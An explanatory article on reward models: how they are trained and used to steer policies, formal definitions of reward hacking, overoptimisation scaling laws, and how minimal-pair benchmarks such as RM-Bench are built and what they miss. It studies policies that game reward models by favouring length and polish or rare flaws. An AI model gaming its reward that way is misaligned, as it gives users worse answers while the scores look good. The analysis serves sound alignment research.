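# Does reward model accuracy on minimal pairs predict how exploitable it will be?

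## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to exploit one?

A reward model is a program, usually a language model itself, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number rating how good the answer is. Developers use that number to improve a second language model, the policy. They either train the policy to produce high-scoring answers, or draw many answers from it and keep the one with the highest score. Both methods search for high scores, so they tend to find answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too high.

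*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test set in which the same language model writes most of the right and wrong answers, gives a small example. The prompt is a question about what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The first answer correctly presents the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and a reward model named URM-LLaMa-3-8B scores it 4.48. The second answer changes only "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes it wrong, and scores 4.47. The third answer repeats the error, adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and scores 4.66, the highest of the three.

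The first two answers form a minimal pair, meaning they are the same except for a small edit that makes one of them wrong. In ordinary preference data, the two answers may differ in length, tone, format and content all at once, and a label marks the better one. A reward model's aggregate preference accuracy is the share of these ordinary pairs on which it scores the preferred answer higher. A reward model could do well on ordinary pairs by tracking length and polish, and still barely separate an answer that says superposition from one that says entanglement. Accuracy on minimal pairs may therefore better predict what happens once a policy starts to optimise the score, but this has to be tested. The cat example gives some reason for care. The reward model gets the minimal pair right, by a hundredth of a point, but the answer a policy could exploit is the long one, which is outside that pair.

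### Training on preference pairs

The standard recipe, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, starts from a language model and adds a small layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single number, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. Human annotators (or another model) compare two answers to the same prompt and mark one as chosen, $y_c$, and the other as rejected, $y_r$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, then converts the two scores into a probability that the chosen answer wins:

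$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the cat answers were training pairs and the scores were Bradley-Terry scores. The correct answer scores 0.01 higher than its one-word variant, so the model gives it a 50.25% probability of being preferred, and the loss is 0.688. A probability of exactly 50% would give a loss of 0.693. The correct answer scores 0.18 lower than the longer wrong answer, so for that pair the probability falls to 45.5% and the loss rises to 0.787. If the correct answer scored two points higher than a wrong one, the probability would be 88% and the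 loss 0.127.

These formulas use only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score wouldn't change the results, so a score of 4.48 has no meaning by itself. The loss also doesn't depend on why the chosen answer scores higher. If the chosen answer in the training data is usually the longer one, a score that rises with length will lower the loss.

To test the finished model, researchers usually compute its pairwise accuracy on a set $D$ of labelled pairs that it did not see in training:

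$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_c,y_r)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r)\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the better answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is one half on the two pairs that compare the correct cat answer with each wrong one. A better answer that scores 0.01 higher counts as much as one that scores two points higher. The formula is the same for ordinary preference pairs and minimal pairs; only the contents of $D$ change. Both tests are static, since the answers are fixed in advance and no policy is optimising against the reward model.

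Besides Bradley-Terry models, Lambert describes verifiers trained on single answers labelled right or wrong, and language models prompted to act as judges. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these, and programmatic checks such as unit tests, as stand-ins for what the developer wants. The proxy reward is the score that the policy optimises, and the gold reward is the trusted measure of quality that the proxy stands in for.

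### How the score steers a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, where the developer draws $n$ answers from the policy, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. If the three cat answers were the candidates, best-of-3 would return the long wrong one. The policy's weights don't change, but the selected answers follow a new distribution, and a larger $n$ moves that distribution further from the original.

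The usual measure of how far is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For an optimised policy $\pi$ and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from which it started, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

In words: draw answers from the optimised policy, ask how many times likelier each one has become, and average the logarithms. The result is zero when the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the literature uses a closed formula,

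$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which gives about 0.64 nats at $n=4$ and about 5.93 nats at $n=1024$. The second figure means that a typical selected answer has become some 377 times likelier than before. Since the growth is logarithmic, each further doubling of $n$ adds only about 0.69 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had assumed was exact, is an upper bound. It is close to the true divergence when each answer is so improbable that the $n$ draws almost never repeat, which is normal for long text. It can greatly overestimate the divergence when there are few possible answers. For example, if a policy outputs only 0 or 1, each with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is.

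Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind much of the early work, each round goes as follows. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. A further network, the value function, estimates for every token how much reward was to be expected from that point. The difference between the reward obtained and the reward expected is the advantage, $A$. The update then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable, by maximising

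$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. Once $\rho$ has moved past the edge of the interval in the desired direction, the gradient is zero and the push stops. The clip limits each step. It does not limit where many steps can lead.

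Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value function. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The cat answers show how this can magnify a small error. Their scores have a mean of 4.537 and a standard deviation of about 0.087, so the advantages are −0.65 for the correct answer, −0.76 for its incorrect one-word variant and +1.41 for the long wrong answer. The long answer scored only 0.18 points above the correct one, but the update pushes the model strongly towards it and makes the correct answer less probable almost as strongly as the incorrect variant. Lambert explains that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages in groups whose rewards are close together.

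Developers can limit how far the policy moves from a reference model by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence between the two from the reward. *DeepSeekMath* describes this penalty as the standard way to prevent over-optimisation of the reward model in PPO. The penalty has become less common, and Lambert reports that many adaptations of these methods for training reasoning models switch it off.

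### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the failure. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

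A proxy reward function is hackable if it and the true reward function rank some pair of available policies in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, it is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal exists among the robot's possible cleaning plans. The cat example also fits the definition, because a policy that always gives the long wrong answer earns more proxy reward than one that always gives the correct answer.

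However, the definition is too strict to help much in choosing between reward models. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set of policies includes every policy that chooses actions at random, with any probabilities, then two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically. For finite sets of policies, they showed that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added a missing condition to this result, which excludes a degenerate case. Practically every learned reward model is hackable, because it has errors somewhere. But Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability does not guarantee hacking, since training may never come near the policies that the two functions rank differently.

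*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what developers fear, but it only classifies a proxy as hackable or not, based on a fully optimised policy that real training seldom reaches. Comparing reward models requires a measure of degree. In this graded sense, exploitation is a gain in proxy reward that the policy obtains through the reward model's errors, without a matching gain in gold reward. Measuring it requires a gold reward that is practical to compute thousands of times.

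### The overoptimisation curves

Human judgements were too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy with best-of-n or PPO, recording both the proxy score and the gold score throughout. Most later work on the subject starts from this design.

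Gold reward first rose and then fell, while proxy reward kept rising. The stage at which the two part company is overoptimisation. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the measure of distance from the initial policy, and with that policy's average reward set to zero, the fitted curves for gold reward are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method and each proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much real improvement the proxy delivers at the start and $\beta$ how quickly its errors eat that up. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. At twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence, the gain is gone and the selected answers are no better than unselected ones. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form on data up to $n=1{,}000$,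 about 6 nats, and then tested it up to $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The prediction held. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so the policy could go further before quality dropped.

One prompt from the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten samples, the response with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Among a hundred, it was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. At 30,000 samples, the gold score was back up at 0.55. Results for single prompts are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

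Gao and colleagues also found that PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so the same KL distance does not indicate the same amount of optimisation under both methods. Adding a KL penalty did not increase the gold reward at any given distance. It acted like stopping early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The curves also fit results beyond the original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning form also fits methods that train on preference pairs with no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold measure. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and studied how the amount of preference data affects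 the gain from optimisation. In their account, the achievable gain grows as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Because of the logarithm, ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation.

All these gold rewards are models too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want, and that their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They also began to test whether a static measure predicts the outcome of optimisation. They hypothesised that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or the amount of training data, and found what they call weak evidence for this. The comparisons were ordinary pairs of sampled answers, not minimal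 pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a finer test would have predicted the decline in gold reward any better.

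## How are minimal pairs built, and what do they test?

Minimal pairs come from linguistics. "Bat" and "pat" differ in one sound and mean different things, which shows that English speakers treat the two sounds as distinct. Researchers who build language software borrowed the idea to check whether a program that scores well on an ordinary test has learned the task or only a shortcut. Ordinary test items usually come from the same source as the training items, so a shortcut that works on one set also works on the other. A reward model's aggregate preference accuracy has the same weakness. The early work tested classifiers, which sort text into categories such as "positive review", but the tests for reward models use the same methods and have some of the same problems.

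### Small edits that change the right answer

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommended that people who build a data set also build contrast sets for it. Experts, preferably the people who built the data set, list the abilities it should test. They then take items from the test set and edit each one by hand, just enough to change the correct label. They don't look at any model's output while editing, because that would bias the edits towards that model's mistakes. For example, in one sentence from a data set about the order of events, an astronaut's career followed a normal progression "once she was picked", so the picking came first. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order.

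Formally, a contrast set around an item $x$ is a sample from its neighbourhood,

$$\{(x',y') : d(x,x') < \varepsilon\},$$

where $y'$ is the correct label of the edited item $x'$, $d$ measures the distance between two items and $\varepsilon$ is small. In practice nobody computes $d$, and the experts judge what counts as a small edit. A model's consistency is the share of contrast sets in which it gets every item right, including the original.

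Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten data sets and tested a model on each that was at or near the best of its day. These are six of the results, in per cent (for DROP the first two figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit):

| Data set | Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | Does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
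| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two images? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP | Questions about numbers in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Consistency is low partly because it requires a correct answer on every version of an item. Someone guessing on a true-or-false item with two edited versions would get all three right only one time in eight. The IMDb row is easier to interpret because each review has only one edited version. The classifier missed 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edited versions. Those add up to 22.0%, close to the 22.2% of pairs on which it failed at least once, so in nearly all the failed pairs it seems to have got only one version wrong, giving the same verdict before and after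 the edit.

The last row shows that an ordinary test can miss a large weakness. The parser has to decide which word a phrase describes. In "demanded talks with great urgency", the last three words describe the demanding, while in "demanded talks with local US commanders", the final phrase describes the talks. The same kind of parser scores 95.7% on the standard benchmark for this work, but it got both versions right in only 17.3% of pairs. Since each case has just two reasonable answers, Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser almost never changes its choice in response to the phrase.

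To check whether the edited items were harder or badly made, the researchers tested themselves on four of the data sets, with nobody answering items they had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb and by 6.8 on a reading test called Quoref, where the model's score fell by 15.1. Harder items may therefore explain some of the model's drop on Quoref, but they explain little of its drop on IMDb.

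Gardner and colleagues also describe a limit of these tests that matters for reward models. Failing an item shows that the model is wrong about some texts near it, but passing doesn't show that the model is right about all of them, because nobody can write out every nearby text.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to make such edits to film reviews, reversing the verdict while keeping the text coherent and changing only what was necessary. One worker changed a scene from "worst ever" to "wildest ever" and raised the rating from three stars to eight. A simple linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews scored 80.0% on other originals but 51.0%, about chance, on revised ones. BERT, a neural network already trained on a large body of text, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. On a second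 task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, BERT fell from 72.2% to 39.7% when workers had revised the first sentence (chance is about 33%). The drop therefore depends heavily on both the model and the task, and a model that handles small edits well in one domain may not do so in another.

Kaushik and colleagues also added the revised texts to the training set, which is where the name "counterfactually augmented data" comes from.

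### Edits that should leave the verdict alone

A minimal pair tests whether a model responds to a change that matters, but a scorer must also be unaffected by changes that don't. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method for testing language software one ability at a time, which covers both requirements. It has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple items with known answers, often made from a template. An invariance test applies an edit that should not change the verdict. A directional expectation test applies an edit that should move the verdict in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

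CheckList reports how often a model fails each kind of test, rather than how far its accuracy falls between an original and an edited test set. For example, if a tweet says an airline should be the first to fly to Cuba, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" shouldn't affect whether the tweet is positive. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of such place-name swaps, where a failure means that the verdict changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. Adding a sentence such as "You are lame" shouldn't make a tweet more positive, but the same service's score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases. The closest result to a before-and-after comparison is for negation. BERT was right on 91.5% of the ordinary test sentences that contained a negation, but it failed 74.0% of template sentences in which a neutral remark separated the negation from a positive word, as in "I wouldn't say,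 given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great."

Both kinds of edit can be written as conditions on a reward model. Let $e$ be an edit that makes a right answer $y$ wrong, and $h$ an edit that changes only its presentation. A good reward model should satisfy

$$r(x,y) > r(x,e(y)) \quad\text{and}\quad r(x,h(y)) \approx r(x,y).$$

A minimal pair tests only the first condition. On the Schrödinger's cat answers, the reward model met the first condition by 0.01 but missed the second by 0.19, so the long wrong answer scored higher. Testing both kinds of edit together would reveal this failure, and RM-Bench partly does this.

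### How RM-Bench makes its pairs

RM-Bench covers chat, code, mathematics and safety, and Liu and colleagues made the pairs differently in each.

For chat they took 519 factual prompts and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answer them. They then had GPT-4o corrupt its own answers, using a long prompt with 23 worked examples to overcome its reluctance to write falsehoods. In one of those examples the two cruciate ligaments of the knee become three. Human annotators checked that each right answer was correct and that each wrong one contained the planted error. Only 183 prompts survived, about a third. (A table in the paper lists 129, but the published percentages fit 183.)

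For the code and mathematics pairs, Liu and colleagues drew several answers to each prompt from GPT-4o and kept one right and one wrong answer, both unedited, using unit tests or the known solution to tell them apart. One coding task asks for a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer and rounds halves away from zero. The right answer treats halves as a special case. The wrong one calls Python's built-in rounding function and incorrectly states that it rounds halves away from zero. The two programs differ in structure as well as in the error. They are still well matched, since the same model wrote both, and across the 529 mathematics items the right and wrong answers in full format both average 720 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

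Safety pairs are even less like minimal pairs. For 157 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the right answer helps and the wrong one is a refusal from GPT-4o, which was instructed to be overcautious. For 284 harmful prompts, the right answer is GPT-4o's refusal and the wrong one comes from a different, uncensored model. A reward model can distinguish a refusal from a set of instructions without detecting any subtle detail, so scores are much higher in this domain than in the others.

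Each answer then appears in three styles. GPT-4o tends to write long answers with Markdown headings, bold type and lists. Liu and colleagues had it remove the Markdown to make a plain detailed version, then summarise that to make a concise one. This restyling adds differences even within the chat pairs. The concise cat answers differ in one word, but in the plain detailed versions, the right answer also dates the thought experiment to 1935 and says it is only a metaphor, while the wrong answer does neither.

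### Working through the style matrix

With three styles on each side, every prompt gives nine comparisons. Each cell shows the percentage of chat-domain prompts on which FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored the right answer higher.

| Style of the right answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
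| Concise | 83.61 | 3.83 | 2.19 |
| Detailed | 99.45 | 66.12 | 49.73 |
| Detailed with Markdown | 100.00 | 80.33 | 66.67 |

Below the diagonal, the right answer has the richer style. Averaging those cells gives easy accuracy:

$$\frac{99.45+100.00+80.33}{3} = 93.3\%.$$

On the diagonal both answers have the same style, which gives normal accuracy:

$$\frac{83.61+66.12+66.67}{3} = 72.1\%.$$

Above the diagonal, the wrong answer has the richer style. This is hard accuracy:

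$$\frac{3.83+2.19+49.73}{3} = 18.6\%.$$

The average of all nine cells is 61.3%, which is the chat score that Liu and colleagues report for this model.

Length affects FsfairX's accuracy far more than Markdown does here. When one answer is concise and the other detailed, its choice depends almost entirely on length. It is right 99.45% of the time when the detailed answer is correct and 3.83% of the time (7 of 183 prompts) when the concise one is. Adding Markdown to one of two detailed answers moves accuracy by about 15 points in either direction.

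The pairs on the diagonal don't fully control for length. In chat, the wrong detailed answers average 406 tokens and the right ones 351, while right and wrong concise answers both average 40. Accuracy is 83.6% on concise pairs and about 66% on detailed ones. Errors may be harder to spot in longer texts, but a model that favours length would also lose points on the detailed pairs. The published figures don't separate these two explanations.

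High accuracy on hard comparisons is evidence of attention to content only if accuracy on easy ones is also high. A scorer that always picked the shorter, plainer answer would get 100% on the hard comparisons and 0% on the easy ones, whatever the answers said. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct leans toward this pattern in the 2024 results, with 69.4% on hard comparisons, the highest among the top 20, and only 57.5% on easy ones. The labels also assume that a bare correct sentence is better than a full, useful explanation with one mistake, which some readers would dispute.

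### The scores

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The best, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1% over the four domains, with 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. Its domain scores ranged from 95.7% on safety to 54.5% on code, and on hard comparisons it scored only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Nemotron-340B-Reward, about forty times larger, had a slightly lower average of 69.5% but did better on hard comparisons, with 56.1%.

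Scores have risen since, though the evidence is limited. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model with a method that gives less weight to training pairs whose outcome depends on presentation. The model scored 74.2% overall and 54.4% on hard comparisons. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training of the same base model gave 72.2% and 49.8%, so the newer base model alone was enough to beat the best overall score of 2024. The paper compares these small models only with reward models from 2024, so its figures may not be the best scores of 2026.

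Minimal pairs account for less than 3% of a model's overall RM-Bench score. Chat counts for a quarter of the average, and pairs like the one-word cat example are found in one of chat's nine cells, where concise answers are compared with each other. The hard comparisons contain no minimal pairs, because the two answers always differ in style. Liu and colleagues also looked for a correlation between RM-Bench scores and the behaviour of trained policies. Such a correlation would therefore be stronger evidence about matched pairs and style bias than about minimal pairs.

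### Near misses

Other test sets make the wrong answer plausible by having it answer a slightly different request. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs, of which 319 are adversarial. For the largest adversarial group, the researchers took an instruction and searched the same data set for a similar but distinct one. A weak model answered the original instruction to produce the correct answer, and a stronger model or a person answered the similar one to produce the wrong answer. The wrong answer therefore tends to be better written but off the point. For a second group, GPT-4 wrote the altered instruction. For a third, it wrote a polished but unhelpful answer directly, though most of its attempts were either correct or obviously wrong. The researchers wrote the remaining adversarial pairs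 by hand.

The researchers then filtered the adversarial candidates made by these methods. Four judges built on ChatGPT each compared every pair in both orders, and a pair stayed in only if the judges failed to pick the right answer in most of the eight comparisons. Finally, the researchers checked the remaining pairs and corrected or discarded doubtful ones.

Reward models of the time did poorly on LLMBar. One trained on human preferences scored 70.0% on the 100 natural pairs and 38.0% on the adversarial ones, while GPT-4 with a plain prompt scored 93.5% and 73.1%. The reward model's adversarial score is well below chance (50%), so it tends to pick the wrong answer on those pairs, as one would expect if it rewards polish. However, the adversarial pairs are designed to set a strong writer against a weak one, and the filter selects for mistakes that ChatGPT makes. Gardner and colleagues warned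 against this practice. The 38.0% shows that the reward model can be misled, but not how often a policy's answers would mislead it.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) followed LLMBar's approach in *RewardBench 2*, a test set in which the reward model must score one right answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Most of the prompts are unpublished requests from real users. For the 495 items in the Focus set, a language model rewrote the user's prompt slightly, and answers to the rewritten prompts served as the wrong answers. For example, one user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The wrong answers discuss the bombings' effects on international relations, on the environment and on American public opinion, so each could be a good answer to another question.

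The Factuality set, with 475 items, is closer to RM-Bench's chat domain. Some of its answers are ordinary model output, and others come from a model instructed to make subtle factual errors. In an item about cricket, one wrong answer includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. The wrong answers differ from the right one throughout, because Malik and colleagues did not make them by editing errors into copies of it.

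Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in the paper, scored 98.4% on Focus and 84.6% on Factuality. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored 80.5% and 75.5%. Focus can therefore barely distinguish the best reward models, even though the reward models of 2023 did badly on pairs built on the same basic idea. The likely reasons are that models have improved and that Focus is not filtered to keep only the items that some judge gets wrong.

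### What spoils a pair

The simplest defect in a pair is a wrong label, and constructed pairs tend to have fewer of these. Zeng and colleagues cite agreement rates between human annotators of 66% and 63% for two well-known sets of ordinary preference data. On a sample of LLMBar, experts agreed 94% of the time. But carefully constructed pairs can still be mislabeled. In RewardBench 2's Factuality set, two language models judge each answer separately, and the answer gets a label only if they agree. If each judge is wrong about one answer in ten, about 1.2% of the agreed labels will be wrong when their mistakes are independent, and 10% when they make the same mistakes. Malik and colleagues spot-checked these labels. For the Focus set, they checked the method by hand but not every item.

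Some labels are correct about an answer's conclusion but don't account for errors in its reasoning. One mathematics item in RM-Bench asks for which values of $x$ the function $\tan(\arccos(x^2))$ is defined. The answer marked right reaches the correct conclusion, but its Markdown version misstates the range of $\arccos(x^2)$ as 0 to π. The answer marked wrong gives the correct range, 0 to π/2, but makes a mistake later. A reward model that checked this step carefully might prefer the answer marked wrong and lose a point. Planted errors can also be doubtful. The prompt that RM-Bench used to corrupt chat answers includes a worked example in which salt becomes pepper in a recipe for tomatoes and eggs, which changes the dish but hardly makes the recipe false.

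Editing can also leave traces that models detect. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original film reviews from revised ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On their second task, it did little or no better than always guessing the more common class. They also trained classifiers on revised reviews alone. The linear classifier scored 91.2% on other revised reviews but 58.3% on originals, so a model can score well on edited text by relying on a shortcut.

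Traces of editing do less harm when the edits run in both directions. Kaushik and colleagues had workers turn positive reviews negative and negative ones positive, so knowing that a review had been revised would not reveal whether it was positive or negative. In RM-Bench's chat domain, only the wrong answer is corrupted, so a reward model could pass by recognising corrupted text, without knowing any of the facts. GPT-4o restyles both answers, which may hide some of the traces. A stricter design would also put harmless edits into the right answers, like those in CheckList's invariance tests. reWordBench, which Malik and colleagues list among related benchmarks, applies harmless changes such as paraphrases and typos to existing test items.

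For predicting exploitation, the most serious defect in a minimal pair is a planted error that no policy would make. Best-of-n can only select answers that the policy has written, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce them. Other worked examples in RM-Bench's corruption prompt include an answer that credits Isaac Newton with the theory of relativity and one that lists the operating system Ubuntu as a web browser. Current language models seldom make such mistakes, so a reward model that accepts them might never cause a developer any problems. Conversely, a reward model could reject every planted error and still accept the mistakes that its policy does make. Minimal edits may also be too simple, as Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals*. They found that training on looser, more natural rewrites improved sentiment classifiers, in some settings by more than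 training on hand-edited examples did. That result concerns training, so it is only indirect evidence about tests.

RM-Bench's code and mathematics pairs avoid this defect, because GPT-4o made the errors while trying to answer correctly. However, the two answers in each pair are less closely matched, since they differ in many ways besides the error. The errors were also sampled from GPT-4o before any optimisation, so a different policy optimised against a particular reward model may make different ones.

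## Why might accuracy on minimal pairs reveal exploitability, and why might it miss it?

A reward model can do well on ordinary pairs by rewarding length and polish, which only correlate with quality. A policy can make its answers longer and more polished without making them more correct, which is usually easier than getting the facts right. Wang and colleagues call such traits "survivor features" because they survive when training reduces many aspects of quality to one number.

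A minimal pair removes these cues, so a reward model can beat chance only by responding to the error. Suppose two reward models both score 90% on ordinary pairs, but one scores 80% on minimal pairs and the other 55%. The one at 55% probably relies more on the cues for its accuracy on ordinary pairs, which gives a policy more to exploit. This prediction assumes, however, that a reward model that detects errors well doesn't also reward style.

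### What matched pairs measure

A simple model with invented numbers shows what happens when that assumption fails. Let the reward be

$$r = a\,c + b\,s + \eta,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $s$ is the amount of style in arbitrary units, and $\eta$ is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, independent for each answer. The difference between two noise terms has a standard deviation of about 0.71. If the wrong answer has $\delta$ more units of style than the right one, the reward model's accuracy is

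$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a-b\,\delta}{0.71}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the accuracy of three reward models on three kinds of pairs.

| Pairs | Model 1 ($a=1$, $b=0.5$) | Model 2 ($a=0.6$, $b=0$) | Model 3 ($a=0$, $b=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer has one more unit of style | 98% | 80% | 92% |
| Same style | 92% | 80% | 50% |
| Wrong answer has one more unit of style | 76% | 80% | 8% |

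Model 3 responds only to style, and its accuracy on minimal pairs correctly predicts that it is exploitable. When style usually favours the right answer, as in the top row, Model 3 looks better than Model 2. But when both answers in a pair have the same style, Model 3 can't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

Model 1 is more accurate than Model 2 on matched pairs (92% versus 80%), but a policy can exploit only Model 1 through style. Under Model 1, two extra units of style offset a wrong answer, and with three extra units the wrong answer outscores the right one about 76% of the time. Accuracy on matched pairs doesn't reflect this because $b$ drops out of the formula when $\delta=0$, leaving only $a$ relative to the noise.

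When the wrong answer has one more unit of style than the right one, accuracy ranks the two models correctly, with Model 1 at 76% and Model 2 at 80%. RM-Bench's hard accuracy works in a similar way. But if the difference in style is less than 0.8 units, Model 1 still scores higher.

Accuracy on real minimal pairs may also understate the noise. The model above treats the noise in the two answers as independent, which is reasonable for answers written separately. But the answers in a minimal pair share nearly all their words, so many of the reward model's errors affect both scores equally and cancel. If the two noise terms had a correlation of 0.9, Model 2's accuracy on pairs with the same style would rise from 80% to 99.6%, with no change to Model 2 itself. Best-of-n mostly compares separately written answers, where the noise doesn't cancel, so a reward model can score well on minimal pairs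 and still have plenty of noise for a policy to exploit.

### Rare errors under selection

Accuracy can miss exploitability because it averages over pairs, while best-of-n selects the highest-scoring answer. Suppose half of a policy's answers to a prompt are right, 49% are wrong and score below every right answer, and 1% are wrong but have a flaw that makes them outscore every right answer. If a tester pairs right and wrong answers at random, the reward model ranks 98% of the pairs correctly. But best-of-n returns an answer with this flaw whenever at least one is among the $n$ samples, which has probability $1-0.99^n$.

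| $n$ | Returns a flawed answer | Returns a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 74% |
| 6 | 6% | 93% |
| 16 | 15% | 85% |
| 64 | 47% | 53% |
| 256 | 92% | 8% |

Selection works well at first because a right answer soon appears among the samples and scores higher than the ordinary wrong ones. After about $n=6$, the rare flaw starts to dominate. The reward model's accuracy on the static test is still 98%, because the model itself doesn't change as $n$ grows.

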